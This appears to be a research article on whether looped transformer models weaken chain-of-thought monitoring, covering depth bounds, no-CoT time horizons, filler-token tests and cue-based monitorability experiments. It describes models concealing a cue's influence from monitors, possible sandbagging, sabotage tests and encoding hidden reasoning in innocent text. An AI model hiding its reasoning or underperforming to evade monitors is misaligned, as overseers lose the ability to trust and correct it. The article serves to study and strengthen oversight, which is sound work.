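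| Design | How hidden results reach the next token | Longest unread path over 1,000 tokens or steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32 layers | Attention, upward only | 32 layers |
| Looped, separate caches | Attention, upward only | 80 layers |
| Looped, last loop's cache shared | Attention, from the last loop to the first | 48,032 layers |
| Coconut, 32 layers | Final state replaces the token | 32,000 layers |
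| Full-bandwidth, 32 layers | Final state joins the token | 32,000 layers |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | Decoder state enters the next token | 48,000 layers |

To calculate a bound, an evaluator therefore needs to know not only the loop count but also which loop's cache each loop reads, and whether the stated depth covers one token or the whole output. The evaluator would need the same details to calculate a bound from OpenAI's statement that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

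### Thirty-two layers run twice

A common defense of looping is that running 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than running 64 layers once. At the width and context length of the earlier example, both have a depth of 64 × 82 = 5,248.

This is correct as a claim about capacity, provided that each loop keeps its own cache. Copying the weights of the looped model's 32 layers into both halves of a 64-layer model produces a model that computes exactly the same function, so a single looped pass can't do anything that a 64-layer model of the same width couldn't. The reverse isn't true, because the ordinary model can use different weights in its upper half. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* compares models that apply 15 layers per token, some with 15 separate sets of weights and some with seven sets that they partly reuse. After the longest training runs, the ordinary models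 predicted text slightly better at every width. This doesn't show that both kinds of model would learn to write out their reasoning equally often, but it gives no reason to expect a looped model to hide more at the same depth.

But the depths may not stay equal. The operator of a looped model can raise its loop count after training, whereas no setting can turn a 64-layer model into a 128-layer one. Raising the invented model's loop count from three to 12 would increase its depth from 6,560 to 24,272 with the same weights. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with an average of 32 loops and also tested it at 64, which by the Redwood formula increases its depth from about 10,700 to about 21,100. Among open-weight models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

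How much this matters depends on whether the extra loops are useful, which depends on training. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking was trained with four loops and did much worse at eight, so raising its count would make it deeper but less capable. Huginn was trained with randomly varying counts and tolerates more loops. In the LSTM-style experiments, a small model built like Huginn also benefited from additional loops when trained with varying counts. The equal-depth defense is therefore safer for a model with a fixed training count than for one trained to work at many depths. Sheffield and colleagues think the most important figure to track is the greatest depth a developer uses in practice, but they also see value in knowing the greatest depth at which the model still performs well. Finding the second figure for a looped model requires testing its accuracy above the deployed loop count.

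### Capacity without use

A depth bound measures capacity, but not how much of it a model uses or whether the model uses it for anything relevant to monitoring. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, is an extreme case. Each of its 61 layers runs two normalization procedures of about 100 steps each, for a total of about 12,200 steps. Each procedure works on 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out any reasoning of interest. Sheffield and colleagues regard the resulting high score as a flaw in their definition. Without these procedures, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

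Hidden reasoning can also increase while the bound stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues discuss training a model to do several steps of its chain of thought in one forward pass. This training adds no layers and no new kinds of output, so the hypothetical 32-layer model would still have a depth of 2,624, but a monitor would have fewer written steps to read.

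## Measuring what a model can do without writing

Training can teach a model to do more reasoning in each pass without changing its depth, so evaluators also need to test the trained model. They make it answer problems immediately, without a chain of thought, and see how hard the problems can get before it fails. They usually report the result as a no-CoT time horizon, which measures difficulty by how long the problems take humans.

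Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured a horizon of this kind in December 2025. A larger group that included Greenblatt extended the work in *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper covering 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarize the method and results in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From answers to minutes

1. The group took questions from 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills, such as hiding a message in ordinary text.
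2. They estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model.
3. They blocked reasoning before the answer, using prompts written for each benchmark and limits on the output format. Many questions allow only a single token as the answer.
4. They corrected the scores for lucky guesses.
5. They fitted a curve to success rates against human time and read off the point where it crosses 50%.

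Anyone who repeats the third step on a commercial model must also confirm that it worked, because some models reason in tokens that the user never sees. If the provider reports how many of these tokens the model used, the count should be zero for every answer.

The correction for guessing rescales accuracy so that chance becomes zero:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that gets 70% of four-option questions right has a corrected accuracy of (70 − 25) / 75 = 60%. If the questions have two options, the same 70% becomes 40%.

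The curve is a logistic function, which falls smoothly from one to zero as tasks get longer. One way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(k × log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the chance that the model solves it, and k sets how much p falls each time t doubles. The horizon h is the task length at which p is one half, since the logarithm is zero when t equals h.

A hypothetical model with a horizon of three minutes and a k of 0.5 would solve 62% of 90-second tasks, 38% of six-minute tasks and 18% of 24-minute tasks, so success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no cutoff at the horizon. When the curve is this shallow, small changes in accuracy also change the horizon a lot. If the model's success rate on three-minute tasks rose from 50% to 55% and k stayed the same, the horizon would increase to four minutes. With a k of 0.25, the same improvement would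 increase it to 5.2 minutes.

To estimate the uncertainty, the group repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and model runs. They also allowed for errors in the human times. Some benchmarks already had recorded times, the group ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of real times.

The group's second measure of difficulty was the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed for each question. O3-mini tried every question eight times, and the group used the shortest successful attempt, which makes questions look easier and so lowers the token horizon. The group dropped any question that o3-mini never solved, which could raise the horizon by removing failures on hard questions. The token measure is easier to relate to monitoring because it estimates how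 much text a model could leave out.

### Three minutes, doubling every year

*Think Fast* estimates that GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon of the 14 models, at about three minutes or 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The three-minute figure is rough, with a 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Since 2019, the time horizon has doubled every 373 days (interval 167 to 691 days) and the token horizon every 437 days. Ward and colleagues found roughly the same time trend when they used only questions with measured human times, left out any one model, or added longer answers and multi-turn tasks. Within individual subjects, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

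Models have improved faster when they can write. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon for software tasks with written reasoning doubled every 182 days. At these rates, the horizon quadruples in a year with writing and doubles without it, so the ratio between the two doubles each year. The two measurements used different tasks, but the faster growth with writing fits Ward and colleagues' explanation that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. A text monitor may therefore cover a growing share of what models can do, even though what they can do without writing is also growing.

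The absolute amount matters more for judging whether a model could plan something harmful without writing it down. Ward and colleagues think three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough to make long-term plans to gain power or to collude with other copies of the model. If the trend continues, this would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. GPT-6 Astra has probably passed seven minutes already. Rough estimates range from eight minutes to an hour, although the standard curve fits its results badly.

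### Size, depth and better prediction

*Think Fast* compares 35 open-weight models and finds that a doubled horizon goes with 4.2 times as many parameters or 1.3 times as many layers. The comparison can't show how much of the horizon comes from depth, which would be useful to know for looped models, because models with more layers usually also have more parameters, and many are newer and trained on more text. If depth alone explained the second figure, doubling the number of layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold. That would be alarming if looping had the same effect, but a looped model repeats old layers instead of adding new ones.

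General improvement in language modeling is another possible explanation. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research in which no-CoT reasoning improved with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text). The research treats no-CoT ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. Another proxy is how well a model can control the content of its chain of thought, which reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase.

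The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity have greater no-CoT ability after fine-tuning. If so, part of any gain from looping may come from having a better language model. An evaluator could check this by comparing a looped model with an ordinary one of equal perplexity. If the looped model still had a longer horizon, the difference would be harder to explain by better prediction alone. Any gain that did come from better prediction would still be a concern, because a monitor can't read silent reasoning whatever its cause.

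### Filler tokens and repeated questions

*Think Fast* also tests whether filler tokens improve answers given without a chain of thought. It adds the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to a chosen limit, after the question. The evaluator writes the same sequence for every question, so the filler can't contain intermediate results. If the filler makes answers more accurate, the model must have done useful computation in the hidden states at those positions, and someone reading the filler would learn nothing about that computation.

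Repeating the question also gives a model extra positions, and it lets the model process the first words again with the whole question available. A transformer processes each word using only the text up to that point, so the first words of a question can draw on the rest only in a second copy. The repeated words add no new information, so better answers again reflect computation that the text doesn't describe.

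Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, whereas loops add sequential steps between input and answer. Testing a looped model with and without filler at each loop count would show whether filler and loops can substitute for each other. If filler helps a lot at one loop but hardly at all at five, the extra loops are probably doing work that the model could otherwise spread across positions.

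Filler can improve even a very capable model's answers. When researchers ran the test on GPT-6 Astra, it scored 77% on competition mathematics without filler. Ten counting tokens raised that score by about two percentage points, 100 by 9.5, and 500 by 12, but 1,000 did no better than 500. The steady increase up to 500 makes it less likely that the filler merely changed how the model interpreted the prompt. But on a set of numerical questions about scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

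A horizon measured without filler may therefore be too low for judging a text monitor. The evaluator can try several lengths of filler, but should choose the best length on one set of questions and report the score on another, because the highest of several noisy scores overstates the model's ability. Filler tests also don't show whether a model would use this ability on its own. A string of counting numbers would look odd to a monitor, but a model might learn to use ordinary sentences about a harmless topic as filler instead.

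### The Thinking Machines loop study

Running one model at several loop counts comes closer to isolating the effect of loops than comparing different models does. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports such a study. The AI company published it on November 20, when it released two looped models with open weights. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token. Thinking Machines ran its monitorability experiments on a research version that lets the user choose the loop count.

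The research model has 24 layers, and Local Model Watch's *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026) specifies that the loop covers layers 6 to 17. The user chooses how many times those 12 layers run, while the other 12 run once. The model has 26.4 billion parameters but uses only about 3.4 billion per token in a single pass, and each additional pass adds the equivalent of about one billion more.

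| Loop count | Effective depth | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 layers | No-CoT horizon of 16 seconds |
| 3 | 48 layers | No-CoT horizon of 37 seconds |
| 5 | 72 layers | Loop count used in training |
| 10 | 132 layers | Score on a serial-reasoning benchmark still improving |

Going from one pass to three doubled the effective depth and multiplied the horizon by 2.3. At the rate in *Think Fast*, ordinary models took about 15 months to improve that much. The comparison of open-weight models would suggest a much larger gain, about sixfold, from doubling the number of layers. But in that comparison, a 2.3-fold gain came with nearly six times as many parameters, while looping added none. Repeated layers seem to be worth less than the new layers of a larger model, though the comparison is rough because a horizon also depends on the choice of questions.

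The one-pass result probably exaggerates what looping contributes. Local Model Watch gives the research model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which don't forbid written reasoning, and these also collapse at one pass:

| Benchmark | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software tasks) | 0.7% | 47.4% | 48.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 56.3% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
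| BrowseComp (web research) | 29.4% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| JobBench (office work) | 22.8% | 63.8% | 63.3% |
| MMMU Pro (questions with images) | 63.6% | 71.4% | 73.2% |

A score of 0.7% on DeepSWE suggests that running only one pass impairs the model generally, not just its silent reasoning. An ordinary 24-layer model trained to run once would probably have a horizon longer than 16 seconds, which would make the gain from looping smaller than 2.3-fold. Measuring that gain cleanly would require a single-pass control like the one Geiping and colleagues trained for Huginn. The study is stronger evidence about the effect of changing an existing model's loop count.

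Most of the ordinary benchmarks in the table barely improved beyond three passes, but the serial-reasoning score kept rising up to ten, twice the number used in training. A developer who chose the number of passes from ordinary benchmarks would probably stop at three and could miss the extra serial-reasoning ability. Someone with the open weights could still raise the number later. However, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking did much worse at twice the number of passes it was trained with.

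The gains from looping probably do not come from better recall of memorized facts. Thinking Machines found that extra passes improved performance on two benchmarks that test the use of long documents, but not on four that mainly test knowledge. If looping helped the model recall stored answers, the knowledge scores should have risen too.

The model's chain of thought became shorter as the loop count rose, but stayed legible at every count. The extra loops may carry out some steps that the model would otherwise write down. But running only one loop may also impair the model, so that it writes more to correct its mistakes. Comparing text length on questions that the model solves both with one loop and with more would help separate these explanations. Legibility is also limited evidence, because a short, clear text can omit the step that matters most for monitoring.

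A looped model can still write plenty of text for a monitor to read. In *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis compares the three-pass Inkling 2 Mini with Qwen3.8 27B, which gets the same score on the tester's index of benchmarks. Inkling 2 Mini averaged about 152,000 output tokens per task, 38% more than Qwen's 110,000. Qwen uses about five times as many parameters per token, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

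Thinking Machines also tested the research model for agentic sabotage, meaning covert harm done while carrying out a task, and found no upward trend as the loop count rose. This is mildly reassuring, since the same increase in loops had lengthened the no-CoT horizon. But the model's 37-second horizon is far below GPT-5.5's three minutes, and sabotage that avoids notice may require more unwritten planning than this model can do at any tested loop count. A larger looped model could behave differently.

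### Errors that raise or lower the estimate

Ward and colleagues describe their horizon as a lower bound on hidden reasoning, mainly because the test may not bring out everything a model can do. Reasoning models normally write at length before they answer, so having to answer immediately is unfamiliar and may lower their scores. Better prompts help, and a little fine-tuning on the answer format with unrelated questions might too. If a looped model gives more malformed answers at one loop than at three, the additional loops will seem to have improved its reasoning when they only improved its formatting. Reporting the share of answers that the grader couldn't read would reveal this.

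Other errors make the estimate too high. A model may remember the answer to a published question, and some benchmarks in *Think Fast* deliberately test factual recall. *Think Fast* keeps its datasets private so that they stay out of training data, but this doesn't help with older questions that models have already seen. New questions with the same structure and different numbers are a better check.

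A model can also reason inside its answer. If a coding task allows a long response, the model can work out the problem in comments before it writes the final line, and in a multi-turn task it can leave notes in earlier messages. A monitor could read that text, so the result should not count as silent reasoning. Single-token answers prevent this but exclude many realistic tasks. Reporting results for short and long answers separately shows how much the format matters. A model could also hide reasoning in a long answer by encoding intermediate results in innocent-looking text, which would let it do more unseen work than a single-token test can measure.

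Benchmarks that are too easy create a different problem, because once a model solves nearly every task, the results no longer show how much longer a task would have to be before the model fails. Keeping many such benchmarks can flatten the curve and push the 50% point far beyond the longest real task. Removing them leaves mostly benchmarks on which the model is weak, which tends to make the estimated horizon too short. The only real remedy is to add longer tasks.

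| Problem | Likely effect on the horizon | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar answer format | Too low | Try several prompts; report unreadable answers |
| No filler or repeated questions | Too low | Test several lengths of filler |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Fine-tune the model on similar tasks |
| Memorized answers | Too high | Write new questions |
| Reasoning tokens hidden by the provider | Too high | Confirm a count of zero for every answer |
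| Readable reasoning inside the answer | Too high | Compare with single-token answers |
| Human times estimated too long | Too high | Time people on a sample of the questions |
| Too many easy tasks | Unstable, often too high | Add longer tasks |

Some of these errors matter less when an evaluator compares loop counts within one model. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, both horizons double and their ratio stays the same. The 2.3-fold increase in the Thinking Machines study is therefore probably more reliable than either the 16-second or the 37-second horizon on its own. The evaluator still has to turn off any early stopping so that each run uses its full loop count.

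## Comparing monitor accuracy as loops increase

A model that can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning may still write down the information a monitor needs. To test this, evaluators plant an influence on the model's answers, so they know what the monitor should find. They then run the model at several loop counts and measure how often the monitor detects the influence in the text.

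In the usual design, the evaluator asks a question several times, then asks it again with a cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B more often with the cue, the cue must have influenced some of those answers. A monitor then reads each chain of thought and decides whether the model relied on the cue.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI turned this design into a scored test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The summary in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists 13 evaluations, only some of which use planted cues. In others, the monitor must identify which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or predict something about the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark, scores planted cues in much the same way and adds conditions in which the prompt tells the model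 to hide the cue's influence.

### From a cue to a score

Nobody can tell which individual answers depended on the cue, because the model might have given some of them anyway. The success rates do give a minimum, however. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time with a cue that points to the right answer, and 50% of the time without it. Out of 100 attempts with the cue, 80 succeed. At most 50 of those would have succeeded anyway, so the cue must account for at least 30:

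total effect = 80% − 50% = 30 points

minimum flag rate = 30 / 80 = 37.5%

The monitor should therefore flag at least 37.5% of the successful answers. If it flags only 25%, the score is:

monitorability score = 25 / 37.5 = 0.67

In general:

monitorability score = min(flag rate / minimum flag rate, 1)

The flag rate covers only successful answers given with the cue. The score is capped at 1 because the cue may have influenced more answers than the minimum, so extra flags aren't necessarily mistakes. Evaluators average the scores for each question, leaving out those where the cue didn't help.

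The cap can hide a real decline. In the invented case, the flag rate could fall from 100% to 40% without changing the score. MonitorBench's score also ignores false alarms, so a monitor can get the maximum score by flagging every answer, or by flagging 37.5% of answers at random. Guan and colleagues instead multiply the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate, the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

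### Ouro at four, six and eight loops

Wang and colleagues published the first systematic comparison across loop counts in October 2026. They ran Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking at four, six and eight loops on eight tasks from MonitorBench, some of which they redesigned. In the logic, science, engineering, health and safety tasks, the cue is the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it is information the model should take into account: a user's preference, a reference fact or a piece of legal evidence. The software didn't support Ouro's exit gate, so every token went through the full number of loops.

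Each task had a standard condition, which simply included the cue. In a concealment condition, the prompt also asked the model to keep the cue's influence out of its reasoning. Another version warned the model that a monitor was looking for that influence. These are the scores under concealment, as percentages, for a monitor that read only the chain of thought:

| Task | 1.4B, 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
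|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 47.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 43.1 |
| Health | 39.4 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| Safety | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.7 |
| Legal judgment | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 92.2 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 92.0 |
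| Preference | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| Average | 63.4 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 59.6 |

The smaller model's scores on logic, science and engineering fell with each increase in loop count, and its logic score dropped by almost half. The larger model's scores on those tasks rose slightly at six loops before falling at eight, and its engineering score ended only four points lower. Wang and colleagues describe the other five tasks as relatively stable. That is mostly right, but the smaller model's health score rose by 20 points, more than its science score fell.

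The logic, science and engineering tasks also had the longest responses. At four loops, their responses averaged between 6,400 and 10,300 tokens under concealment, while no other task averaged more than 2,400. Extra loops may therefore matter most on problems that need a lot of reasoning, though three tasks are too few to establish that.

In the standard condition, the average score barely changed for the larger model and fell by about two points for the smaller one. But on the science task, the larger model's score fell by 16 points and the smaller model's fell by 17, the same as under concealment. On that task, the models seem to mention the cue less at eight loops even without instructions to hide it.

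### Success rates and text length

Extra loops could lower the monitorability score by damaging the model, since a monitor may struggle to interpret confused reasoning. Wang and colleagues found little sign of this in the success rates. Under concealment, average success rose from 66.7% at four loops to 67.2% at eight for the smaller model, and from 76.1% to 77.0% for the larger one. Across 32 cases (eight tasks, two models, and the concealment and monitor-warning conditions), they found no significant correlation between changes in success and changes in monitorability (rank correlation −0.13, p = 0.49).

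Text length is another possible confounder, because a short chain of thought gives the monitor less to read. OpenAI found that models are generally easier to monitor when they think for longer. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often nearly match a larger model's capability while being easier to monitor, though this takes more computation. If extra loops made Ouro write less, its score might fall for that reason alone.

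Response length can't explain the smaller model's biggest drop. Its logic score fell by 36 points between four and eight loops, while its average response grew slightly, from 10,276 tokens to 10,592. The larger model's logic responses became 16% shorter, so length may have contributed there. Across the 32 cases, changes in length and changes in monitorability had a correlation of 0.25 (p = 0.17). This isn't statistically significant, but a positive correlation is what one would expect if length mattered, and 32 related cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

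### Could the deeper model have solved the problem itself?

If extra loops let a model find the answer without the cue, its chain of thought need not mention the cue. The monitorability score partly adjusts for this. If success without the cue rises from 50% to 65% in the invented case, the minimum flag rate falls to 15 / 80 = 18.75%, so a monitor that still flags 25% of answers now gets the maximum score.

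The success rates suggest that Ouro still needed the cue. The last column of this table applies the minimum-flag-rate formula to the smaller model's average success under concealment:

| Task and loop count | Success without cue | Success with cue | Minimum share due to cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 4 loops | 8.5% | 54.0% | 84% |
| Logic, 8 loops | 13.0% | 49.0% | 73% |
| Science, 4 loops | 33.6% | 52.4% | 36% |
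| Science, 8 loops | 36.9% | 59.3% | 38% |
| Engineering, 4 loops | 15.8% | 64.2% | 75% |
| Engineering, 8 loops | 10.5% | 56.7% | 81% |

These averages are only a rough check because they include questions that the monitorability scores leave out. But the minimum share of successes due to the cue fell only on logic, where it was still nearly three-quarters at eight loops.

One published example illustrates the same point. The smaller model had to find the temperature of oxygen after a drop in pressure. At four and six loops, it kept returning to the user's suggested answer. At eight, it never mentioned the suggestion, wrote that its formulas didn't give the right result, and chose the suggested answer anyway. A monitor that searched for mentions of the suggestion would miss this, but one that checked whether the answer followed from the working could catch it.

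Other examples are harder to classify. In a logic puzzle, the model treated the user's guess differently as loops increased. At four loops, its text referred to the guess 22 times and treated it as the target. At six loops, the text referred to the guess six times, and the model used it to check its own reasoning. At eight loops, the text didn't mention the guess. Using a guess as a check is a real change in method, and a monitor that looks for reliance on the guess may reasonably not flag it. Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the trend, so the examples don't show how common each pattern was.

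Even if the model did hide its use of the cue, the result is weak evidence of how much reasoning it can hide, because copying a supplied answer takes almost no computation. In tests, Gemini models sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning, but wrote out their reasoning when a hint took real work to use. The Ouro results are therefore mainly evidence of how likely a model is to mention what influenced its answer, and much weaker evidence of whether it needs to write in order to reason.

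### Running a model beyond its training

Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with four loops, so the runs at six and eight loops test it outside its training conditions. Wang and colleagues also considered two loops, but the model repeated itself too often on the harder tasks, so their comparison starts at four.

Stable success rates don't rule out other damage from extra loops. The prompts for the preference and legal tasks asked for an answer and an explanation. In selected examples, the smaller model gave an explanation at four loops but returned only a letter at eight. In the standard condition, where the model had no instruction to hide anything, a monitor that read only the smaller model's final answers scored 93% on the legal task at four loops and 32% at eight. For the larger model, the monitor's score rose from 96% to 99%. The smaller model seems to have become worse at following instructions,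 and this could also have affected its chain of thought.

An evaluator can't estimate a monitor's accuracy from effective depth alone. The 1.4B model at eight loops and the 2.6B model at four both apply 192 layers per token, but the monitor's logic scores under concealment are 41.8% for the first and 73.6% for the second. The models differ in both size and loop count, so this comparison can't isolate the cause of the gap.

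All of these results come from one family of small models, Ouro. Wang and colleagues chose it because they knew of no other open family that reasoned well and let users vary the loop count. They also tried Huginn on 700 grade-school mathematics questions, and its scores under concealment were below 1% at every loop count from four to 64. They left Huginn out of their main comparison because these low scores probably reflected poor reasoning and instruction-following rather than an almost complete failure of monitoring. Huginn often wrote an unrelated calculation and then put the suggested number at the end, as in 11 − 6 − 2 = 15, and it sometimes repeated a sentence until it ran out of space.

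### Which questions count

For the loop comparison, Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the cue improved success at all three loop counts. This was sensible because every score for a given model and condition then covered the same questions. But this filter excludes problems the model already solves reliably, so the results may not apply to them.

The filter is also noisy, because the model attempted each question only four times per condition. If the model got a question right half the time with or without the cue, the cue would appear to help in 36% of comparisons by chance, and at all three loop counts in about 5% of cases. A monitor that correctly ignored the cue on such a question would receive a lower score.

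More attempts would make the filter more reliable but might leave few questions. When researchers used Guan and colleagues' stricter filter on three DeepSeek models, only 3% to 5% of the questions in one mathematics set qualified on average. The qualifying questions also differed between models, which makes comparing them less reliable.

### Nanbeige and ordinary models

Wang and colleagues also compared the looped Nanbeige4.2-3B with six ordinary models, each similar to it in number of parameters, distinct layers or layers applied per token. The scores below are for a monitor that read only the chain of thought, averaged over the eight tasks.

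| Model | Layers applied per token | Standard | Concealment | Monitor warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (looped) | 44 | 81.4 | 78.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 70.3 | 76.9 | 90.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 | 72.5 | 66.2 | 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 73.4 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 47 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 93.5 |

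Nanbeige scored highest in two of the three conditions and nearly highest under concealment, so looping alone doesn't seem to make a model hard to monitor. But the models also differ in training data, post-training and general ability, any of which could outweigh a modest effect of looping. Nanbeige's 44 layer applications are also within the range of ordinary models. Its results are good evidence against treating every looped model as suspect, but they don't show what happens at Ouro's depth or beyond. Kuhn and colleagues reported in September 2026 that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than normal chain-of-thought models in one setting.

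All seven models scored higher when the prompt warned them about a monitor than they did in the standard condition. Wang and colleagues suggest that such warnings can backfire because a model may discuss them in its chain of thought. On one health question in the standard condition, Nanbeige treated the user's guess as something to verify, and the monitor didn't flag it. When warned about the monitor, Nanbeige wrote that it was supposed to argue for the guess without acknowledging it, and the monitor flagged this.

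This fits OpenAI's March 2026 finding that current reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought. It also complicates the Ouro results, because if a model often discusses the request for concealment at four loops but rarely does at eight, its score will fall even if its loops do no more of the reasoning. An evaluator could check for this by counting mentions of the request separately from mentions of the cue. Requests for concealment may also stop backfiring, because Pachocki and colleagues found that some kinds of training can give models more control over their chains of thought.

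### Controls for a better comparison

A good comparison includes an action-only monitor, which reads the final answer and any actions but not the chain of thought. Comparing its score with the text monitor's shows how much the chain of thought adds. On the logic task under concealment, the action-only monitor scored 4.5% for the smaller Ouro model at eight loops, while the text monitor scored 41.8%. The chain of thought had become less informative but was still much more useful than the answer alone. OpenAI found a similar advantage for monitors that read the chain of thought in almost every setting it studied.

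Evaluators should also test a monitor that reads both the chain of thought and the answer, as a developer's monitor probably would. With both, the monitor's logic score for the same model fell from 77.9% to 59.7%, half the drop seen with the chain of thought alone. This is puzzling because the answers alone revealed so little. The monitor may judge the same reasoning differently when it also reads the answer.

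Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as the monitor throughout. On the logic task they also tried two OpenAI models, and all three monitors agreed in over 90% of cases. The logic result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one monitor, but they report no such check for science or engineering. Three language models can also make the same mistake, so human labels for a sample of responses at each loop count would provide a separate check. If the monitor agrees with the human labels less often as loops increase, part of the fall in its score comes from the monitor itself.

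A fixed false-positive rate matters because a monitor may flag fewer answers without becoming less accurate. Suppose that at four loops it flags 60% of successful answers with a cue and 30% of those without one, and at eight loops it flags 35% and 5%. The flag rate for cued answers has dropped by 25 points, but the gap between cued and uncued answers is still 30 points. To compare loop counts fairly, an evaluator can have the monitor give each response a suspicion score, then set the threshold at each loop count so that it flags, say, 5% of uncued answers. Some of the uncued prompts should include an irrelevant remark from the user, since a monitor can easily clear a response when the prompt contains no remark for the response to discuss.

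To control for text length, it is better to compare responses of similar length to the same question than to cut long responses short, which could remove the sentence that mentions the cue. In an invented example, a monitor catches the cue in 40% of short responses and 80% of long ones, whatever the loop count. At four loops, half the responses are short, so it catches 60% overall. At eight loops, 80% are short, so it catches only 48%. Matching for length would remove the 12-point drop, but the monitor would still miss more cues if a developer deployed the model at eight loops. The evaluator should report the unmatched result for decisions about deployment and the matched result to help explain the drop.

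Cue tests cover only a small part of what a monitor is for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Whether a model mentions a user's guess is a rather distant proxy for that. Redwood Research proposes also testing architectures on real misbehavior from deployment and in simulated settings where a model tries to complete a harmful side task unnoticed while doing its main job. The Inkling sabotage test, which found no upward trend with loop count, is closer to what Redwood proposes. Emmons and colleagues' coverage score could supplement such tests because it needs no planted cue, so the comparison isn't limited to questions on which a cue helps.

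## Testing whether the text or the loops produce the answer

A monitor can score well even if the model didn't need the written reasoning to produce its answer. To test whether the answer depends on the text or the loops, an evaluator has to change each separately and see how the answer changes, if at all.

### A two-way experiment

The basic experiment tests the same questions with and without written reasoning, at a low and a high loop count.

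1. The model writes out its reasoning for each question at its usual loop count, and the evaluator saves the text.
2. The evaluator deletes any sentence that states the final answer, because the model could simply copy it.
3. The model receives the question and the saved text and gives only its answer, once at each loop count.
4. The model answers the same questions at each loop count without the text.

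Saving the text and reusing it in every run matters because a model with fewer loops may also write worse reasoning, and a drop in accuracy could then come from either the text or the way the model used it. The loop count also has to change for the whole input, not just for the answer, because in a model with a separate cache for each loop, the third loop on the answer token reads what the third loop computed for the text.

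Here are results for two invented models:

| Model | Loop count | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| A | 8 | 65% | 85% |
| B | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| B | 8 | 25% | 85% |

The main effect of text is its average benefit across the two loop counts, and the main effect of loops is their average benefit with and without text. For model A:

main effect of text = [(80 − 20) + (85 − 65)] / 2 = 40 points

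main effect of loops = [(65 − 20) + (85 − 80)] / 2 = 25 points

Model B has exactly the same main effects, although the two models would be very different to monitor. The interaction, which is the benefit of text at eight loops minus its benefit at two, tells them apart:

model A: 20 − 60 = −40 points

model B: 60 − 20 = +40 points

In model A, loops and text can substitute for each other. Its CoT dependence, the accuracy it loses without written reasoning, falls from 60 points to 20 as loops increase. In model B, they are complements, since extra loops help very little unless the model also writes out its reasoning. A negative interaction like model A's can also appear simply because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the evaluator should use questions hard enough to keep every score well below that.

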